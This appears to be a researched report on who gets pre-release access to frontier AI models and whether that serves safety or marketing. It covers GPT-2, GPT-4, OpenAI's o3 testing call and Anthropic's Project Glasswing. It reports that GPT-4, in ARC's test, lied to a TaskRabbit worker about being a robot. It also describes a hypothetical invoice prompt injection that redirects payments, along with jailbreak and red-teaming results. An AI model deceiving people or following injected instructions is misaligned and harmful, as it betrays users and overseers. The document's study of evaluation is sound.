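# Who gets pre-release access to AI models, and does it serve safety or marketing?

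## What is pre-release access, and what can it be used for?

Pre-release access lets people outside the company that built an AI model use it before its general release. The term covers very different arrangements. A government laboratory might check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a software firm might build a product on it, and a reviewer might try it out after agreeing not to discuss it until launch day. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, are expanding pre-release safety testing amid doubts about the state of the science and the testers' independence, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

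### From checkpoint to launch day

A developer trains a large model over weeks or months and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the developer adds filters and monitoring around it. Outsiders can get access at several points in this process, and what they get differs each time.

Some outside testers get access while a model is still being trained. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it gave snapshots from different stages of training to red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. This began in early March, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen that an AI model drafted and miclchen spot-checked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that outside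 groups would routinely assess its models during training. It was in talks with the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that it named no partner and set no access terms. Early access leaves time to make changes, but an early checkpoint may behave quite differently from the model the public eventually gets.

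Other testers work on a near-final checkpoint. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the model's public release on 7 August. The access window, which is the time between a tester's first access and the release, was four weeks.

In a limited preview, a developer releases a model to chosen organisations but not yet to the public. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, to a group of trusted partners (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*). Another example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use a powerful model to look for security flaws. A preview is partly a test and partly a sale, because people are already doing real work with the model.

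On launch day, partners unveil their products and reviewers publish their reviews, often after a few hours or days with the model under an embargo (an agreement not to publish before a set time). From then on, anyone can test the model, but under worse conditions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that the safeguards on a public model can hide what it is able to do, and that query limits may leave testers without statistically meaningful results. By the time these testers find a danger, the public already has access to the model.

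### Who gets in

Commercial partners want early access to get a head start on their competitors, and the developer grants it to gain customers and have working products to show at launch. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) reported that the payments company Stripe, Khan Academy and the language-learning app Duolingo were already putting it into their products.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review its safety case, which is the developer's argument that the model is safe enough to release. They want to measure how dangerous the model is and have their results taken into account. They also need access to stay in business, which gives the developer some power over them. The developer wants a second opinion and the credibility of having asked for one.

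Academics want material for research and the freedom to publish their findings, and the developer gets specialist knowledge that it lacks in house. Government testers, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), want warning of threats to national security. A developer that gives them access gains their expertise and, presumably, some goodwill from government. Reviewers and online promoters want something to show their audience before anyone else has it, and the developer wants to reach that audience.

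The same organisation can fall under two of these headings. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and sells products built on its models. Microsoft's red team, with more than 70 experts, also tested GPT-5 before release. Constantin reports that Accenture, the consultancy whose staff Anthropic plans to bring in as evaluators, also runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool.

### Two purposes, and a test for each

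Motives are hard to observe and usually mixed, so an access arrangement is better judged by its effects. Pre-release access serves safety to the extent that it raises the chance that someone finds a problem before deployment and that the developer acts on it. It serves marketing to the extent that it brings sales, endorsements or favourable attention.

The claim that pre-release access serves safety can be false for a given model, and so can the claim that it serves marketing. Checking the safety claim requires knowing what the testers found, when they reported it, what the developer changed (more training, a new filter, a delay, a narrower release) and whether the developer's own staff would have caught the problem anyway. A long list of testers in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, doesn't establish any of this. The marketing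 claim is easier to check because there are records of orders, testimonials and headlines.

Building trust is hard to classify as either safety or marketing. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessments guard against blind spots and foster trust in its evaluations and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues likewise list fewer missed dangers and more confidence among governments, customers and the public as benefits of wider access. That confidence has uses beyond publicity. A hospital deciding whether to use a model, for example, needs some grounds for its decision, and an outside test can supply them. But it does so only if the test could have produced a bad result and the hospital would have heard about it; otherwise, the tester's name on the system card works as an endorsement.

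The same pre-release access can serve both safety and marketing. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an accounting software firm a near-final checkpoint four weeks before launch. The firm's engineers discover that an instruction hidden in an invoice can make the model change the supplier's bank details. They report this in the second week, and the developer retrains the model so that the released version ignores such instructions, which prevents thefts. On launch day the firm announces a product built on the model, and its chief executive praises the model in the developer's press release, which brings in sales.

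Now suppose that the engineers report the flaw two days before launch and the developer ships the model unchanged. The praise, the product and the revenue are the same as before, but the safety benefit is gone. Nobody reading the press release could tell whether the developer had fixed the flaw, especially if the contract lets the developer approve the firm's public statements.

### Five questions to put to any arrangement

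These arrangements have no standard form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that external evaluations are increasingly common, but that experts agree on little about the right protocols, the scope of an assessment, or how developers should disclose and act on the results. The important differences between arrangements are who chooses the testers, how early they start, how deeply they may examine the model, who pays, and who may publish the results.

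Developers mostly choose who gets pre-release access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access to leading models remains at the developer's discretion. A tester who embarrasses the developer may therefore not be invited back. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a large survey of the field, includes a proposal for a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access instead, partly so that auditors need not fear losing it after sharing unflattering outputs.

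*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch. The later they get access, the less they can test and the less time the developer has to fix what they find.

A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access also reveals some internal quantities, and white-box access lets the tester see and alter the internals. The version of the model also matters. A helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, shows what the system can do once someone gets past its refusals.

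Commercial partners are the developer's customers, but safety testers may be paid by the developer. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as API credits (free or discounted use of its models through the programming interface). OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it. Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, and when it announced the evaluation plan, it conceded that the money for such work should come from pooled or government sources.

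Pre-release access can come with publication review, which is the developer's right to read, redact or block a tester's report. The sample contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 require testers to get written approval before publishing their research, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a milder version, in which the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, but the evaluators keep editorial control.

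Generous access in one respect does not make up for restrictions in another. Testers can do little with white-box access if they have only a weekend, and people outside the company learn nothing from a thorough test that nobody is allowed to mention.

### GPT-2: journalists first, researchers later

The debate over safety and publicity is older than chatbots. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). OpenAI withheld the full model, citing the danger of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and published a much smaller one, about 8% of the size according to MIT Technology Review. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

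Some reporters, however, had already seen the full model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that same month that OpenAI had let a small number of journalists use it but not academics. The journalists' access was followed by headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that the press had early access under embargo but that no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Jack Clark of OpenAI had said the aim was instead to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

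Whatever the intention, the February arrangement does badly on the safety test. It drew a great deal of attention and kept the model from the people best placed to study the risks OpenAI was warning about. EFF also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure. A security researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, but no vendor can fix society's exposure to convincing fake news.

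In May 2019, OpenAI switched to staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 over time so that people could study the effects of each. It also began sharing the largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. By August, four institutions were analysing the full model. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, the Middlebury Institute use by terrorists and extremists, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin detection. The Cornell partners had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI's own work suggested that automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, while a usable system would probably need 99.9% or more.

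These partners had time with the full model before its public release, which the February arrangement had not provided. OpenAI also committed to considering their results and said a partner's finding could change its plan to release the full model within a few months. No finding changed that plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that OpenAI put out four sizes over nine months, completing the release that November. OpenAI said the research made it more cautious, but the effect on the release itself is hard to see.

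### GPT-4: fifty experts and a search engine

In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), OpenAI dates its external red teaming to the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2. It ran a larger effort for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch on 14 March 2023, and engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. Individual testers may have had the model for much less than seven months, since that period starts with recruiting. They worked in rounds. OpenAI guessed where the worst risks lay, the experts tested those areas, and the company added safeguards and had them test again. It also used their findings to retrain the model to refuse harmful requests.

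OpenAI acknowledged that most of the experts it picked had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

Microsoft had commercial access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing it. In February 2023, Microsoft promoted its new Bing search engine as running on a "next-generation" OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT, without naming the model. In the week GPT-4 launched, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Members of the public in the Bing preview were therefore using an early version before OpenAI ran its internal adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March.

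OpenAI also asked outside expert forecasters how the way it released and publicized a model might speed up a race between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would each reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI said that quiet launches have limited effect when a model has new abilities that people can easily try.

The best-known outside test of GPT-4 came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. In one exercise, the model messaged a worker on the TaskRabbit website to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But ARC could not fine-tune the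 model (train it further for the task), and it never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published the day it released the model, lists experiments on the final version and with ARC's own fine-tuning as necessary for a reliable judgement.

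## How do safety evaluators and academic researchers get access?

The ARC team that tested GPT-4 is now called METR, and it still sees unreleased models only when a developer invites it. A few other specialist groups also get access by invitation. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own. SecureBio tests for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and Irregular tests hacking ability. Other researchers have to apply to a programme, which usually offers free use of a model already on sale. One exception was OpenAI's December 2024 call for applications, which offered outside researchers at most six weeks with the first of two unreleased models.

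### By invitation

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, found from the public record that METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Many people in AI safety had assumed that METR had standing access to the big developers' unreleased models. The only recent case he could find of a developer giving an evaluator a model before deployment was Google DeepMind sharing Gemini with UK AISI. DeepMind left the safety training in place and did not let the testers fine-tune the model.

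Stein-Perlman's count uses a strict definition that excludes external red teaming, which developers reported plenty of at the time. By his rough figures, red teaming meant a few specialists probing a model freely for about ten hours each, while a proper evaluation meant a largely automated set of tests that took a team some 10,000 hours to develop. A biologist who probes a model for a day can show that it gives a dangerous answer, but can say little about how it behaves over thousands of attempts. Stein-Perlman also relied on public information, so he would have missed any test that both the developer and the evaluator kept quiet.

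Developers kept the number of outside testers small partly because they feared leaks. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that developers held outside testers to strict confidentiality because they feared that news of a model's abilities would get out. Stein-Perlman accepted that early sharing raises this risk, and added that release dates and examples of misbehaviour might also leak.

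Giving evaluators access also took staff time. Anthropic said that working with METR took "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch conceded that deep access might be hard to engineer, but questioned why it would be hard to provide ordinary API access, either to the model customers would get or to a version without safeguards.

The developers also point to a shortage of qualified people. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of this industry body, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use outside assessors. The Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few experts combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's abilities. That is probably true, but the invitation system helps prolong the shortage, since groups can hardly gain experience with unreleased models without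 access to them.

Invitations have become more common since Stein-Perlman wrote. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning biology lab work, and hacking. For gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. It judged that few groups outside the large developers had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so it asked outsiders to review its methods. The review took several weeks. OpenAI says that it changed the final procedure in response and that it published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions.

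### What gets an evaluator invited

OpenAI says it works with "qualified" assessor organisations but does not define the word. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment especially valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules call for extra protection), when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the developer lacks the data or expertise. It says a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from any threshold.

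The Forum wants assessors to have rigorous methods, knowledge of the particular risk and independent judgement. Before they receive sensitive material, they must also show that they can keep it secure. Even then, developers should give them only the information the job requires.

These are sensible requirements, but a group that met all of them would still not be entitled to access. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of each assessment to the developer. It describes practices that various members use or have considered, without saying which member does what. It offers no procedure for a new group to apply for access or challenge a refusal. It also says a developer's own staff could carry out some of the open-ended assessments, provided they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the main tests.

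Developers have trouble judging evaluators too. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said at an October 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for telling which evaluators are trustworthy, and in what areas. Without one, developers will presumably go back to the groups they already know.

Developers' choice of testers also determines much of what gets tested. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers brought in outsiders before release mainly for work that matched their internal priorities. Anthropic and the chatbot company Inflection, for example, both sought out biosecurity experts. OpenAI opened the process somewhat in 2023 by recruiting publicly for a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts. A researcher worried about a risk the developer hasn't thought of, or would rather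 not study, is unlikely to be invited.

### OpenAI's open call of December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, and invited safety and security researchers to apply to test them before release. *Early access for safety testing* asked for new evaluations and for controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably in scenarios that widely used models could not carry out. It gave three examples, two of them from METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI said the programme would not replace its formal testing or red teaming.

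The announcement did not require applicants to have a degree or an employer. According to VentureBeat, the application form asked for the researcher's focus, past experience, published papers and code, which of the two models they wanted, and what they planned to do with it. These questions favour people with a track record, though the process is still much more open than access by invitation. OpenAI did not announce how many places there were or how it would rank applicants.

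Applications closed on 10 January 2025, three weeks after the announcement and just after the Christmas and New Year holidays. OpenAI promised to select people on a rolling basis, starting immediately, but published no decision date, so outsiders can't tell how long selection took. It launched o3-mini on 31 January. A researcher who got access on the day of the announcement could have had 42 days with the model before the public did. One who applied on the last day had at most 21 days, minus the time OpenAI took to decide. Testers had to wait several weeks for the larger o3, but it did not launch until 16 April, so researchers who chose it may have had longer.

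Some people got access to o3-mini without going through the programme. On 4 January, six days before applications closed, OpenAI put a near-final checkpoint on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to break models' safeguards. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) reports that their attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% against the earlier model o1.

### The terms

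OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) consist of four short clauses, on top of the Business Terms that govern all use of its API.

The first clause limits use to safety research and forbids researchers from sharing their access, so a professor who was accepted could not give the login to a doctoral student.

Under the second clause, the service is a beta that OpenAI may change, interrupt or cancel. OpenAI may withdraw any feature without notice, and it may read the researchers' prompts and the model's answers to enforce the terms. So OpenAI could watch a critical study develop and end it. Nothing suggests that it did so, and a company has good reason to monitor people trying to get dangerous answers from an unreleased model. But researchers have no right under the terms to an explanation or a minimum period of access.

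The third clause forbids copying the model's abilities into another model, trying to extract OpenAI's technology, using outputs to train any model, and infringing intellectual property or privacy rights. Most of these restrictions protect OpenAI against competitors, but the clause also prohibits some safety research. For instance, a team could not use the model's unsafe answers to train a filter that recognises such answers. It also could not try the kind of attack that Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described at the October workshop, which recovers parts of a commercial model through its public interface.

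Under the last clause, researchers do not have to give OpenAI feedback, and OpenAI can use any feedback they give without restriction. This is generous to the researcher but odd for a safety programme, since someone who found a serious danger had no obligation under these clauses to report it before launch. OpenAI also had no obligation to respond.

None of the four clauses restricts publishing, while invited evaluators sign agreements that require OpenAI to approve what they publish. The applicants had less secure access to the model but, as far as these clauses go, more freedom to talk about it.

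### What one team did with its access

Researchers at Mondragon University and the University of Seville in Spain won a place and tested o3-mini. They used ASTRAL, a tool they had built in which one language model writes dangerous requests and another judges the answers. The requests cover 14 subjects, from terrorism to animal abuse, in styles such as slang or role-play, and can draw on current news. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that they ran their first tests on 21 January and their last on 29 January, two days before launch.

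Of 10,080 requests, 87 produced answers that the team read and confirmed as unsafe. In the newer and larger batch of tests, more than half of the unsafe answers concerned controversial politics, and many of the requests that produced them mentioned President Trump's pardons of the January 6 rioters. What counts as unsafe depends partly on culture. The Spanish team noted that it had to judge an answer in favour of civilian gun use, which readers elsewhere might find unremarkable.

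The total was also low because OpenAI's interface rejected 4,491 of the requests (about 45%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. Without them, the rate of unsafe answers rises from 0.9% to 1.6%. The team could not switch the filter off and did not know whether the public version would have it. It recommended that OpenAI rerun the blocked requests if the filter was left out. Invited groups that tested GPT-5 for biological and hacking risks had access to it both with and without safeguards, so they could see what the model itself would do.

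The Spanish team soon used its access to compare o3-mini with a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek-R1. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered almost 12% of 1,260 such requests unsafely, and concludes that o3-mini is much safer. OpenAI's filter again blocked many of the requests, so part of the difference may come from OpenAI's service rather than the model itself. The result was useful to anyone choosing between the two models, and it also made OpenAI look good.

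Arrieta and colleagues hoped that OpenAI would use their findings to correct the model, but they do not report any change, and two days would have left little time for one. In this case the programme found problems before deployment, on a small scale, but probably too late to fix them. OpenAI's page for the programme still gives 10 January 2025 as the closing date and mentions no second round. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to let outside groups assess models during training, for which it will again choose partners by negotiation.

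### Credits for models already on sale

The permanent programmes for researchers offer discounts and do not cover unreleased models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year, for what OpenAI calls its publicly available models. Applicants must be affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research. OpenAI checks that they are genuine and that their proposal fits its research priorities. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December. According to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review ends, so someone who just misses the June review may wait until November. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen put OpenAI's whole review time at four to six weeks.

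Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives free credits for work on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority. It covers the standard models, and Anthropic refuses requests for nonpublic or experimental ones. Researchers used to apply informally by emailing a plan of two or three sentences with some links, and Anthropic promised to get in touch within a few business days. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen recorded that Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks.

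Anthropic also has a programme for scientists who want to use its Claude models in their research, mainly in biology. It has raised the maximum it offers per project from $20,000 to $50,000. Anthropic tells applicants who ask for unreleased models that these are for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

Harrington and Vermeulen listed credit programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection in 2024, but none at Google. Researchers could use Google's models on the same terms as everyone else, through a free chatbot with usage limits or a paid API.

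The largest offer has little to do with safety. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would give 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models to help them make discoveries in science and mathematics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The self-service version, which opened on 23 November, gives an approved researcher three subscriptions for up to a year, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The offer makes academics users of the product, and some may well notice problems with it, but only after its public release.

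In spring 2026 Anthropic tried something closer to independent scrutiny by letting METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies of how people use Claude, each drawing on about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only aggregated results, not the conversations. Anthropic limited its review of their papers to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and agreed that they could publish inconvenient findings. It also reported that the pilot was slow and took a lot of resources, which lends some support to the old complaint about staff time. But most of that effort went into protecting users' privacy, a problem that does not arise when a researcher tests an unreleased model.

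### What researchers asked for

Academics were arguing for better access well before OpenAI's call. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the published research and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that researchers chose projects according to the access they could get and dropped some, including studies of behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Sending prompts and reading the answers was enough for many tests of what a model can do, but research into why a model behaves as it does needed far more access.

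They proposed a "research API", an interface for trusted researchers with relevant projects. It would let them fine-tune a model, see the probabilities behind its choice of words, compare related versions, and keep using an old version after a new one came out. Access to old versions matters because nobody can check a result if the developer has since withdrawn or altered the model. Most of this concerns released models, but a similar interface could also be used for early access, and it would weaken the argument that each new tester takes too much staff time.

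Harrington and Vermeulen were more concerned with who decides which researchers get access. Because developers control the programmes, they can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Harrington and Vermeulen did not show that any developer had rejected a proposal for this reason, but selection was so opaque that an outsider could hardly have shown it. They proposed that an independent body run researcher access, which would probably require legislation.

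### Testing without permission

Uninvited researchers can still open an account on launch day and test the model's safeguards. This often violates the developer's rules. Testing whether a model will write instructions for a weapon, for example, involves asking for them, which makes the researcher look much like a criminal to the developer. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Harrington and Vermeulen describe one case in which researchers were checking whether Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted material, and the company closed several of their paid accounts without a refund.

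Researchers also face some risk of legal action. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and also lets companies sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people entitled to access information do not break it merely by having an improper purpose. On that reading, a researcher who types forbidden prompts into an ordinary account has probably only broken a contract. But the court left open whether breaking the law requires getting past a technical barrier, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought this uncertainty was enough to deter some researchers.

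Longpre and colleagues therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to punish or sue people who test their models in good faith. By August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had explicitly made this promise for security research, such as finding a way to steal data. It was unclear whether any of the six developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's study protected safety research, such as showing that a model gives dangerous advice. The credit programmes do not offer this protection. OpenAI tells researchers who lose their accounts to file an appeal, and Anthropic applies its standard enforcement even to people who say in advance that they will be red teaming.

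Developers can exempt testers from account bans when they choose to. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models through special accounts that would not be banned for the prompts people entered. The organisers kept the testing on secured laptops and gave participants a way to report what they found. Such an event is easier to supervise than thousands of researchers working from home, but it shows that a developer can distinguish testers from criminals if it knows who the testers are.

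It is hard to say how much research the fear of bans and lawsuits has prevented, because studies that were never started leave little evidence. Harrington and Vermeulen thought that suspensions were fairly rare. At the October 2024 workshop, the lawyer Harley Geiger, who supported stronger protection, said that real examples of deterred research would help the case for it, which suggests that campaigners did not have many.

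Researchers who find a flaw may not know whom to tell. Software security has long-established customs for responsible disclosure. Stanford HAI reports that Carlini, who used to test software security for a living, said his own procedure for AI models was to write a paper and put it online. If hundreds of companies have built a flawed model into their products, telling only the developer leaves those companies exposed. To address this, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a system of coordinated flaw disclosure. Developers would document what their model is supposed to do, automated checks would help confirm a reported flaw, and an adjudication process would settle disputes over whether the behaviour was a flaw.

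## Why do selected companies get the strongest models before everyone else?

Anthropic usually turns away researchers who ask for an unreleased model. But in April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access to one, along with up to $100 million in free use. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had an equally good model.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding security flaws and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available,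 because it first needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous uses.

Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. These organisations could use the model to scan their own code and open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

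Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Many were from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and health care. Before getting access, each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list.

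A week later, Anthropic also released a version to the public, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5. Both models were briefly unavailable after a White House directive of 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

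Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, again only to vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the original price, and uses the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. The chosen organisations, which had a much better model than the public in April, now mainly have fewer restrictions on the same model.

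### Who chose the partners, and who could apply

Anthropic chose the launch partners, and its announcement gave companies no way to apply. Only open-source maintainers could seek access, through a separate programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent the next two months privately lobbying Anthropic.

Anthropic said it chose its new partners in June by how much damage an attack on them could do. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a reasonable criterion, but nobody outside the company could check how Anthropic had applied it, or which organisations had met it and still been left out. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that even before the programme, Anthropic's terms barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using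 any of its models.

The US government also influenced who got access. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government, among others, before the June expansion.

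Since 6 October there has been an ordinary application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access:

- Defense Access is open to individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who find flaws in other companies' software for a reward). Applicants verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
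- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission in order to test them. They must supply evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
- Specialized Access covers high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government and sets no deadline.

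Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Glasswing members move into the top tier, but new applicants have to show what the tier below prevents them from doing, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The organisations Anthropic picked in the spring therefore still have an advantage over similar ones it didn't pick.

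### OpenAI's vetted defenders

OpenAI began expanding its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that same spring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. They could apply to join, but companies hoping to join Glasswing could not.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, for jobs such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, gets a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses the fewest requests. OpenAI showed the difference using a publicly known flaw. The standard model refused to write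 an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote one but refused to run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber did both.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to everyone two weeks earlier, and it said the first GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive but not much more capable. OpenAI's partners got a public model with looser rules, whereas Glasswing's first members had a model nobody else could use.

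### The case for a head start

Suppose a web browser with a billion users has a serious flaw. An attacker has to find it and write an exploit, while the browser's maker has to find it, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for people to install it. If a new model speeds up both sides equally, the attacker still has the shorter job.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a mathematical game. The developer moves first, deciding who gets the model and when. A defender and an attacker then race through their steps in rounds, and each side's chance of completing a step depends on the model it has. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn what it fixes. In each round that the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage is *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage when nobody has installed the patch and *c* is the share of users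 who have.

The defender does better in this game only when its model is better than the attacker's. Giving the defender the model first creates that advantage, while releasing it to both sides at once or withholding it from both does not. In Landolt and colleagues' calculations, early access for the defender was also the best choice for the developer, even after accounting for what it loses by delaying the general release. They used a panel of language models to estimate the models' abilities, so the numbers deserve less weight than the logic. The game also has only one defender, so it can't explain why Cisco should get the model before a smaller competitor.

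Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model.

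Outsiders can't yet check the partners' total of 10,000 flaws, because companies keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it. Anthropic has published a check of its own scan of open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. If the partners' total is based on the model's own ratings, it may be too high by a similar margin, but it would still be very large.

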